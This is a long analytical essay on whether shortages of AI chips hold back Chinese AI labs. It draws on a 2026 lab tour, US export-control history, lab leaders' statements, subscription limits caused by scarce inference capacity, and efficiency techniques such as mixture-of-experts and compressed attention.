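# Do compute shortages hold back Chinese AI? The Understanding AI essay of May 2026 and the evidence

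## The May 2026 essay, the trip behind it and the basic terms

Chinese companies release most of the strongest AI models that anyone may download, and build them with far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals have. The United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since October 2022. Few analysts doubt that Chinese developers are short of compute, the AI-chip processing power available to train, test and run models. Analysts disagree about how much the shortage matters and whether more chips would be enough for Chinese models to match American ones.

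*A big lesson of my China visit*, published in May 2026 by the American newsletter Understanding AI, argues that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. Its subtitle gives an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Only the title, the subtitle and a few opening paragraphs are free to read. Those paragraphs describe a group of visitors meeting researchers at the Beijing headquarters of Moonshot AI, a start-up known for its Kimi models. The free text gives no evidence for the claim or the estimate, so support for both has to come from other sources.

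The writer was almost certainly Kai Williams, who reports for the newsletter alongside its founder, Timothy B. Lee. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, thanks Williams as the traveller from Understanding AI. No source gives the exact publication date, but the essay was out by the week of the Trump–Xi summit, when Kevin Xu linked to it in his newsletter, Interconnected.

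### The trip

The media group SAIL organised the trip for a group of mostly American and British writers and researchers. It began on 27 April 2026, the day Chinese regulators blocked Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, and ran into early May. *Mandate of AI* (Wang, 2026) gives the route as Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The travellers give its length as eight, nine or ten days, depending on when each arrived and left.

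Xu estimates that the group talked to researchers from about 85% of the leading labs. His list includes Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.ai, Alibaba's cloud business, ByteDance's Seed team, and the AI teams of the phone and car maker Xiaomi and the payments company Ant Group, along with a Tsinghua University institute and a smaller project, RWKV. Huawei, which makes Ascend, the main Chinese family of AI chips, is not on the list, so Xu learned about Chinese chips on these visits from the people who buy them.

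People who attended the same meetings wrote quite different essays. Another traveller's essay, for the newsletter Exponential View, had a title blaming American sanctions for creating American AI's toughest competitor, which is close to the opposite of Williams's lesson. Both can be true, since a shortage may slow a company down and also push it to use compute more efficiently. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, wrote mainly about a research culture well suited to catching up. Wang was more interested in how the Chinese state decides what the industry is for.

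Some of the disagreements are about facts. White (2026), in *Eight Days in China*, calls it a myth that Chinese researchers outdo Americans by working longer hours, after finding perhaps six engineers at their desks in one lab on a holiday weekend. Xu saw researchers working overtime through a national holiday and thought they were probably sleeping on cots in the hallway. Lambert reported only respect between rival labs, but a reader who said they worked at one of them replied under the post that the tribalism is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor.

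That reply points to the main weakness of such visits as evidence, which is that the hosts choose what visitors see and whom they meet. The Lingua Sinica writer warns that sources at every lab were "doing their best to make a favorable impression", and that the group generally met only a few people at each company. *The Beijing News*, which covered the tour, quoted an unnamed source who called it a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Many of the talks were also off the record. Xu attributes nothing to a particular lab and presents what he heard as composite observations, so a reader cannot tell whether a remark came from one company or from eight. He also says the visitors did not press their hosts about smuggled chips, meaning chips physically brought into China in breach of US rules.

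Still, several travellers came home reporting that compute was scarce, and when researchers at many separate companies raise the same complaint, that is good evidence that the complaint is common. The trip is weaker evidence of how much the shortage holds the companies back, because a conversation cannot establish how many chips a company has or what it would have built with more. A host looking for customers has reason to play a shortage down, but hosts also have reason to exaggerate one, because it excuses any lag behind the Americans and makes good results look more impressive.

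### The terms

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in late 2024, illustrates what an amount of compute is. The company's figure of about $5.6 million for training it became famous. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, explains that DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. The World Economic Forum (2025), which attaches the same sum to DeepSeek's later R1 model, puts the fleet at roughly 2,000 chips. A fleet of that size needs about 58 days to run for 2.8 million chip-hours. With twice the chips, DeepSeek could have finished in a month, or spent the same two months on a run twice as large.

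Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind of calculation that suits AI. A chip's value in H100e is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which can in theory perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

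The unit is useful but crude. It leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips, both of which affect what a large fleet can do. It also doesn't account for how well engineers use the chips. Two companies with the same H100e total may therefore get quite different amounts of work from their chips.

Developers use compute at several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of data, typically by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. According to White, V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Post-training then shapes how the model performs particular tasks. For instance, a developer might give it thousands of programming problems and reward the answers that pass a test.

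DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered only the last, successful pretraining run. As Allen points out, it left out post-training and the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to run. Experiments can take up most of a developer's chips. Some labs told Xu's group that for every chip on pretraining, they keep one on post-training and three on research. A company with 5,000 chips would then have 3,000 on experiments and only 1,000 on the pretraining run, which is one reason the price of a single run is a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs.

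Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, such as a chatbot's replies. The same chips can often do training or inference, but not both at once, so a company whose chatbot becomes popular must find more chips or take some away from training its next model.

An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example. Other companies can host it on their own machines, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this helps a developer without enough hardware to serve every user itself. ByteDance keeps its Doubao model closed, so customers have to use it through ByteDance's own services.

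Distillation is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Suppose a developer gives a leading American model 100,000 mathematics problems, collects the worked solutions and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the stronger model's skill, and the developer uses much less compute than it would have needed to reach that level by trial and error. American companies try to prevent this, and in April 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill against it.

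### US chip controls, October 2022 to May 2026

Export controls are the US rules that require a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese customers. The government first applied them to leading AI chips in October 2022, when it restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that stayed just within the limits. It slowed the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800.

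In October 2023 the US government closed that gap. The new thresholds covered a chip's total processing performance and its performance for a given size, and the A800 and H800 exceeded them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory, making it better suited to inference than to training. The 2023 changes were also meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates. Many companies instead rented chips in foreign data centres, especially in South-east Asia, and used them remotely, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports.

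In 2024 the US also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. This put pressure on Huawei's Ascend line as well as on imports. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited Chinese access to computing power through third countries, including over the cloud, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Renting computing power overseas was therefore still legal when the travellers visited, and it remained so until November 2026, when the US began to require licences for much of it.

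According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the US administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and promised licences three months later. In August it approved the licences on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. By then the Chinese government was raising security concerns about the chip.

The largest loosening came on 8 December 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, and Epoch AI counts it as one H100e. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, which had been the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy.

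The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for such licences with a case-by-case review. Under the new rule, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Chinese companies that wanted the chips for data centres outside China still faced the presumption of refusal.

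Beijing did not want H200s imported. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that it encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". According to the newsletter AI Central, customs agents received orders to block the H200, and the government told Chinese firms to keep Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations, a use that the American rule discouraged. In April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. When Williams and the others arrived a few days or weeks later, Chinese labs were working with older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, rented capacity and smuggled chips.

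### Three views and four questions

Williams's title expresses the view that lack of compute is the main limit on Chinese AI, and that with enough chips Chinese labs would be at or near the frontier. Others accept the shortage but argue that the labs have adapted to it through more efficient models, careful use of small chip fleets and Chinese hardware. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe an industry adapting in this way in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Still others argue that money, training data and access to American models matter as much as chips, so a sudden delivery of H100s would close only part of the gap. Lambert reports in Interconnects that the labs he visited complained about the quality of the training data on sale in China, which gives this last view some support.

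These views lead to different expectations on four questions:

- How much compute does China have? If a single American company really matches the whole Chinese industry, adaptation has a great deal to make up for. If the estimate misses large rented or smuggled fleets, the shortage is milder than Williams's subtitle implies.
- Does the shortage show in the models? The usual yardstick is the capability gap, the number of months after the best US models at which Chinese models reach the same test results. A gap that widens as American fleets grow would favour the compute explanation, though weaker data or less money could widen it too.
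- What happened after the US restricted overseas rental in November 2026? If compute is the main limit, labs that lost rented chips should release new models later or make them smaller. Labs that have truly adapted should show much less strain.
- Can new chips end the shortage? The answer depends on how many Ascend and other Chinese chips the factories can produce, on the supply of HBM, and on whether Washington and Beijing will both let licensed imports through.

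## The view that lack of compute is the main limit on Chinese labs

The best support for the view in Williams's title comes from people who build Chinese models. Several have said, in public or to investors, that American labs stay ahead because they have far more chips. People who hold this view argue that even with equally skilled researchers, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute will usually test fewer ideas, train smaller models and serve fewer users, and that better methods make up only part of the difference.

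### What Chinese lab leaders and visitors say

Much of the public testimony comes from AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu (Z.ai) hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an abridged translation of the event, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed that American compute exceeds China's by a factor of 10 to 100. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge share of their compute into next-generation research, while delivering to customers already took up the vast majority of his side's compute. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese, Lin said 20% and called that "already very optimistic".

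Unlike Lin, two other speakers that day did not put compute at the centre of their answers, so their remarks support the view less than they first appear to. Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report on researchers' pessimism about chips, quoted Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap with the US may be widening. In the fuller translation, Tang's reason was that most American models are closed, so the success of China's open models makes Chinese developers feel closer to the frontier than they are. He didn't mention chips in that passage. The same report quoted Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, as calling chip-manufacturing capacity the primary bottleneck. Yao did discuss chip-making, but he also gave a Chinese company quite a high chance of leading within five years, and he thought the core problem might be a lack of people willing to bet on unproven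 ideas.

A stronger statement surfaced in July 2026, when Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* described minutes of an investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to the minutes, Liang attributed all of China's differences from the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800. Most had arrived in the previous two months, which suggests that DeepSeek had far fewer of its own when it trained its earlier models. He also said that the world's largest models have about 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced models. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train at that scale even if it spent all its new funding on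 compute.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. But a source had described the meeting to the South China Morning Post in June, before the minutes began to circulate, so the meeting almost certainly took place.

The travellers heard much the same. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the labs would obviously buy more Nvidia chips if they could, and that "everyone is limited in progress by not having more of it". Kevin Xu, in Interconnected, called the shortage the most immediate obstacle to scaling. Xu reports that their hosts' "jaws literally dropped" at one meeting when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has for each researcher.

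### How a shortage slows research and training

Xu heard of a 3:1:1 split of compute between research, pretraining and post-training, and also of labs that give about half of their compute to research. The table applies these splits to a lab with 20,000 chips, about the fleet size given in the DeepSeek minutes, and to a rival with 200,000.

| Use | Lab with 20,000 chips | Lab with 200,000 chips |
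|---|---|---|
| Research, at 3:1:1 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Pretraining, at 3:1:1 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Post-training, at 3:1:1 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Research, at about half | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The smaller lab can test fewer ideas. Suppose one experiment takes 200 chips for a week. At 3:1:1, the smaller lab can run 60 experiments at once and about 3,100 in a year, while its rival can run about 31,000. If one in a hundred leads to an improvement worth keeping, the smaller lab finds about 31 and its rival about 310. The real difference is probably less than tenfold, because researchers try their most promising ideas first and later experiments yield less. But improvements build on one another, so a lab that finds them sooner can start looking for the next ones sooner.

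A compute shortage makes experiments smaller as well as fewer. Lin told the summit that in Qwen's early days his team could not run every pretraining experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion. Testing on small models is a sensible way to save compute, and American labs do it too. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and a lab short of chips may not find that out until the main training run.

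Liang seems to think that lack of compute does not limit some kinds of research. In an unconfirmed transcript of his investor meeting, parts of which The Low Down translated, he says that exploratory work, such as studying how a model might keep learning after training, needs very few chips and depends on ideas. If he is right, extra compute helps labs more with testing new ideas at full scale than with coming up with them.

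A small fleet limits a lab most in pretraining. If the larger lab runs its 40,000 pretraining chips for 60 days, it uses 2.4 million chip-days. The smaller lab would need 600 days, or about 20 months, to do the same run on its 4,000. It could cut that to 120 days by using all 20,000 of its chips, but then its researchers would have no chips for experiments for four months. More realistically, it would train a smaller model, and it might also let the run go on longer than it would like. A run of 180 days on 4,000 chips would give it 30% of the compute its rival used, and if the run failed, the lab would lose half a year.

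Lambert came across a case like this on the tour. He told Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that one lab had said how long its pretraining run took, and that he thought it was "way too long". He said most American companies now avoid big runs of more than a few months because they are too risky. He took the run's length as a sign that the lab's largest cluster was small, and he wasn't sure the company would have survived if the run had failed.

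Xu thinks this risk explains why the labs devote so much of their compute to research. A lab with enough compute for only a few large runs needs each one to work, so it tests as much as it can beforehand. A high research share therefore doesn't show that a lab has plenty of compute. In the example, the smaller lab gives the same share to research as its rival but has a tenth as many chips for it.

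The 3:1:1 split also leaves no chips for serving users. That may be nearly true of a lab with few customers, but it can't be true of Alibaba, where Lin said delivery took most of the compute. If a company with 20,000 chips needs three-quarters of them for its customers, it has 5,000 left, which at 3:1:1 means 3,000 for research and 1,000 for pretraining. A company with a popular product can therefore have less compute for its next model than a rival with few users.

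### Too few chips to serve users

Every answer a model gives takes up chip time. When requests arrive faster than the chips can handle them, users see slow replies or error messages. The company running the model can then limit how much each person uses, refuse new customers, raise prices or take chips away from research. Most of these choices reduce its revenue or growth, and lower revenue leaves it with less to spend on training.

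China's labs ran short of compute for inference in the summer of 2025, a few months after the US stopped sales of the H20, which Mint called the chip of choice for inference. Moonshot admitted on X that its Kimi K2 model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW" a few days after launch, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Alibaba suffered less because it had a large cloud business and a model about a quarter the size of K2. Mint judged that inference had become the bottleneck for the Chinese industry, but that the best-funded labs were still launching training runs comparable in scale to Western ones. The shortage was therefore limiting what those labs could sell more than what they could train.

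In January 2026, soon after Zhipu launched its GLM-4.7 model, so many people were signing up for its coding service that the company limited new subscriptions. From 23 January it would accept only 20% of the usual daily number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. Users had faced delays at peak times and errors when they sent too many requests at once, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026). On 12 February Zhipu raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30%, according to Li and Cash's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). Later that month it apologised for the slow release of its next model, GLM-5. KrASIA's *Z.ai apologizes for GLM rollout* says that customers on the top plan got full access first, those on the middle plan faced possible limits at busy hours, and those on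 the cheapest plan had to wait.

The largest case came in July, when Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions two days after releasing Kimi K3 on the 17th. According to TechNode (2026), the company said that requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its cluster close to its limit. It kept all its available compute for people who had already paid, and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity.

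K3 also supports a point Lambert made two months earlier. He told Shao that a Chinese lab could train a giant model, with 2.5 trillion parameters for example, but could barely serve it because it lacked enough of the newest Nvidia server racks. According to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model up to then. Moonshot had enough compute to train it but ran short within two days of offering it to the public. Lambert expects labs to increasingly choose which models to build based on whether they can serve them. He adds that only companies with very high usage will earn enough to pay for the next tenfold increase in training compute.

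These episodes are good evidence that Chinese companies lose sales because they lack chips. They are weaker evidence of a lasting shortage, because any company can underestimate demand for a new product. Zhipu's case is the stronger evidence of the two, because its troubles lasted from January into late February and continued after it had cut sales and raised prices.

### The argument that export controls are working

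Many who hold this view conclude that the US should keep and tighten its export controls. Feith (2026) made this case to the Senate banking committee in June, in *AI and the American Dream*. He pointed out that Chinese AI leaders complain openly about compute, that the Chinese government complains about the controls, and that Chinese firms go to great lengths to smuggle chips. He called these "signs of a policy that is biting". He wanted Congress to pass laws against the smuggling and remote use of American chips, and to tighten limits on chip-making machinery.

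One objection to this view is that DeepSeek and others built very good models with the export controls in force. Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, raised it with Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House. McGuire said that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 hadn't surprised him, because a developer could still build a good model with relatively few chips. He expects the controls to hurt more as each generation of models needs more compute. For example, if a lab has just enough chips for a leading model today, and its fleet doubles every year while the compute such a model needs quadruples, then after three years it will have an eighth of the chips it needs. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute at home to finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time.

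A compute shortage does not by itself prove that export controls work, because they may not be its only cause. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee in April that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the H200s that Washington had agreed to license, though Feith suspects that some in China were holding out for better chips or already getting them by other routes. The available chips are also split among many labs. Lambert thinks Chinese start-ups could increase their compute about tenfold by pooling their chips, but doubts they ever will. Liang, in the unconfirmed transcript, complains that too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model and spreading resources too thinly.

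Still, the export controls are probably the largest single cause of the shortage. Lambert found that the labs would buy more Nvidia chips immediately if they could. Xu, whose essay doesn't argue for the controls, says they made the shortage "irreparably worse". McGuire argues that without the controls China would have built giant data centres with state money, as it has with energy supply.

It is harder to say whether the slowdown is worth its drawbacks. Mallaby doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much, since businesses and armies take longer than that to put AI to use. McGuire answers that a lead of 18 to 24 months would matter, and that tighter controls could produce one. Mallaby also asked whether Chinese developers could evade the controls by renting American cloud computing through disguised accounts. McGuire replied that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely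 on an American company's cloud. He accepted that the controls had loopholes, and Feith told the Senate in June that the cloud loophole was still open.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed China into a national effort to make its own chips, which may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Feith rejects the second claim. He argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so it would have pursued its own AI chips anyway. His examples show that China can build an industry without a foreign embargo, but an embargo could still affect the pace. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical of the controls than Chan. It argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that leaky enforcement is only part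 of the reason.

### Whether labs have an interest in blaming chips

Much of this case rests on statements by Chinese lab leaders, who can use a chip shortage to excuse any lag and to justify requests for money. The moderator at AGI-Next ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. Liang was speaking to investors in a round that raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), and a founder raising money would naturally say that his company lacks resources rather than talent.

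But Chinese labs that want Washington to relax the controls also have a reason not to complain about them, because Feith and McGuire quote the complaints as proof that the controls work. Liang also seems not to have wanted his remarks made public. Bloomberg reported that he suspended a second round of fundraising, partly out of frustration at online accounts of what he had told investors in the first (Fortune, 2026).

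The companies' actions are better evidence of a compute shortage than their statements, because they would be unlikely to turn away customers or seek chips abroad if they had invented the shortage. Zhipu turned away four out of five new coding subscribers in the month it listed its shares in Hong Kong, when it had strong reason to show growth. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers just as demand for its product peaked. According to Mint, Chinese developers have also opened talks to rent Nvidia's newest chips in South-east Asia and the Middle East, through indirect arrangements that usually leave them with fewer chips than their American competitors get.

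None of this shows that compute is the main limit. Liang's account in the transcript is more complicated than his most quotable line, because he also says that the US lead in high-quality labelled data, which post-training depends on, will take about a year to make up, and that neither money nor chips sets the pace. McGuire says every American AI company calls compute its greatest need, and Xu expects that OpenAI's researchers would complain about their allocation too. Complaints of scarcity are therefore weak evidence of who is further behind unless they include a number, and Lin's guess of 10 to 100 times is too wide to settle the matter. A lab with very good methods might stay fairly close to a rival with ten times its compute, but it would have little hope of keeping up with one that had a hundred times as much.

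## The view that Chinese labs have adapted to scarce compute

A second group of analysts agrees that Chinese labs are short of chips but thinks they have largely adapted. These analysts argue that years of US export controls pushed the labs to get more work out of each chip, and that the labs will keep using the methods they learned whatever the US government does next. Some also argue that the controls have backfired by making Chinese labs stronger competitors to American companies.

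Hannah Petrovic argues that Chinese labs have adapted to scarce compute in Exponential View's essay from the 2026 lab tour. PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*, a machine-written summary of the essay, puts China two to three years behind the US in AI compute but its open models only six to eight months behind. On those figures, Chinese labs have made up 16 to 30 months of their compute lag by other means.

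The comparison probably overstates how efficient Chinese labs are, because methods have improved everywhere. A lab with as much compute in 2026 as American labs had in 2024 can use research published since then, so it should build a better model than they did, even if its own staff invented nothing. A fairer test would compare how much compute Chinese and American labs use today to reach the same result, but the leading American labs rarely publish how much they use.

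Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society makes a more cautious case. In an account he and colleagues gave of Shanghai's World AI Conference, he calls compute scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". He found that the labs still want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around having fewer. One drawback is that engineers have to spend time adapting each model to run well on Chinese chips.

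The travellers' reports give this view some support. The Lingua Sinica writer wondered whether Chinese labs emulate more than they innovate, but still counted their efficiency breakthroughs as genuine advances.

### How the labs get more from each chip

The most important method is a design called mixture-of-experts. In a conventional language model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical explainer, reports that the router in each expert layer of K3, Moonshot's largest model, picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Two more experts process every token.

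The table shows how little of each model is at work at any moment.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
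| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

A conventional model of K3's size would need about 27 times as much arithmetic per token as K3 does. The saving is smaller in practice, because a conventional model could match K3's quality with far fewer than 2.78 trillion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic a model needs, but not the memory. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the chips have to hold all of them. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, K3 would take up about 5.6 terabytes, the full memory of 70 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Moonshot stores the parameters in a 4-bit format, which cuts the total to about 1.4 terabytes, or 18 H100s. Such coarse rounding can damage a model, so Moonshot included the rounding in post-training to let the model adjust, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026).

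DeepSeek also uses 4-bit numbers for most of V4's experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that current chips do 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit, so for now the benefit is mostly lower memory use. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do 4-bit arithmetic about a third more efficiently.

Long texts create a separate memory problem. To produce each new token, a model normally compares it with every earlier one, a process called attention. It stores information about each earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. As the text grows, so do the cache and the work needed for each token, from 1,000 comparisons for the thousandth token to a million for the millionth. This matters more now that companies sell AI agents, which may work for hours and build up a very long record of what they have done.

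To deal with this, Moonshot replaced the growing cache in 69 of K3's 93 layers with a set of fixed-size grids of numbers. For each new token, the model fades a grid's old contents, removes what it had stored under a similar entry, and writes in the new information. A fixed-size grid can't return an exact word from hundreds of pages earlier, so the other 24 layers use ordinary attention, which keeps a record of every token. They store this record in a compressed form that DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model.

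With ordinary attention in every layer, a million-token conversation would take up about 4,600 gigabytes of memory in a model of K3's shape. DeepSeek's compressed form would reduce that to about 107 gigabytes if Moonshot used it in all 93 layers. K3's mixture needs about 28 gigabytes. But the fixed grids take up the same space however short the text is, so below about 2,900 tokens K3's design uses more memory than DeepSeek's compressed form would.

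DeepSeek took a different route with V4. Some of its layers merge the records of neighbouring tokens, four into one according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, then use only the merged records that seem most relevant. Other layers merge far more tokens into each record but use all the records. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since those usually matter most. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. If cache memory were the only limit, the same chips could handle ten times as many conversations of that length. The gain is smaller for the short exchanges that make up much of chatbot use.

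It is less clear how well the compressed designs preserve information across very long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Moonshot reports benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of how the attention behaves.

DeepSeek has also found ways to work around the first round of US controls, which limited the speed of links between chips. A mixture-of-experts model puts its experts on many different chips, so data must travel to the right chips and back for every token. DeepSeek's software splits the experts into small groups, and the chips calculate for one group while the data for the next is moving. In general use, this made V4 run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional set-up, and DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. According to the report, once links reach a certain speed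 for a given amount of computing power, making them faster brings little benefit.

These methods reduce the number of chips a lab needs, but the type of chip still matters. Moonshot recommends running K3 on tightly linked groups of 64 or more chips. Lambert had found that Chinese labs didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest equipment of this kind, so Moonshot still depended on scarce hardware despite K3's efficient design.

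### How much compute better methods save in training

DeepSeek's V3, which RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes as a GPT-4-level model, remains the best-known case of a Chinese lab building a strong model with little compute. The widely cited figure of 2.8 million chip-hours, on 2,048 H800s, covers only the final training run. Xu heard from some labs that they split compute 3:1:1, with four chip-hours going to research and post-training for every one of pretraining. If DeepSeek did the same, V3 took about 14 million chip-hours in all, five times the cited figure and enough to keep the same 2,048 chips busy for more than nine months. That is still a small amount for a leading model.

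V3 is also a useful baseline for later models. The arithmetic in a pretraining run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Flash used 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion, so its run needed about three-quarters as much arithmetic. Yet DeepSeek reports that Flash, before post-training, beats V3.2, the last of the V3 series, on most of its tests. This is good evidence of progress, because the same lab got a better model from a smaller run about 16 months later.

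But DeepSeek used its better methods to train on a larger scale as well as to save chips. V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, used 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about three times as much arithmetic as training V3. On the old fleet of 2,048 H800s, working at the same rate, the run would have taken about five and a half months. Even with its new methods, DeepSeek therefore needed considerably more compute for its best model in 2026 than in 2024.

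Moonshot also used its efficiency gains to build a larger model, K3, when it could have matched K2 with much less compute. It says that K3's design, data and training methods together give about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, which means K3's recipe should need roughly 40% of the compute that K2's would need to reach the same quality. But K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2. Unless Moonshot trained K3 on much less data than the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for K2, extra compute contributed more to K3 than better methods did.

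The 2.5-fold gain is still impressive for one year's work. If Chinese labs could repeat it every year, they would make up for a tenfold chip shortage in about two and a half years, provided that American labs did not improve their own methods. But American labs have been improving them, and Moonshot measured the gain against its own earlier model.

Moonshot doesn't seem to think clever methods are enough. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises the company's argument that open-model developers have made rapid progress on post-training and on letting models reason for longer, while most of their models have stayed near one trillion parameters. Moonshot expects the gap with the best closed models to keep widening unless open developers also build much larger models. Larger models need more chips, so this argument, from one of the labs that has adapted best, supports the compute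 explanation.

Better methods can also save compute by making training runs less likely to fail. Moonshot pretrained K2 without a single "loss spike", a sudden jump in the model's errors that can force a lab to repeat part of a run. For a lab that has enough compute for only one or two large runs a year, avoiding these failures may help as much as a faster design.

### American labs can use the same methods

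The weakest point in the case for a lasting Chinese advantage is that the labs publish their methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released detailed reports, model weights and much of their code. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, have already added support for V4's attention design. In South Korea, SK Telecom has built a large mixture-of-experts model that looks up only 2,048 earlier positions for each token, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). American labs can read the same reports while keeping their own discoveries secret.

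If a new method lets every lab do 2.5 times as much with each chip, a lab with ten times as many chips as a rival keeps its tenfold lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar argument. It says that each country soon adopts or steals most of the other's advances, and that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years.

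In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin expects most Chinese advances to reach American models quickly, and even suggests that this turns Chinese labs into "subsidiary development arms" for American companies. He sees this benefit to Americans as a reason to relax the controls. But the quick spread of advances also means that efficiency alone is unlikely to put Chinese labs ahead.

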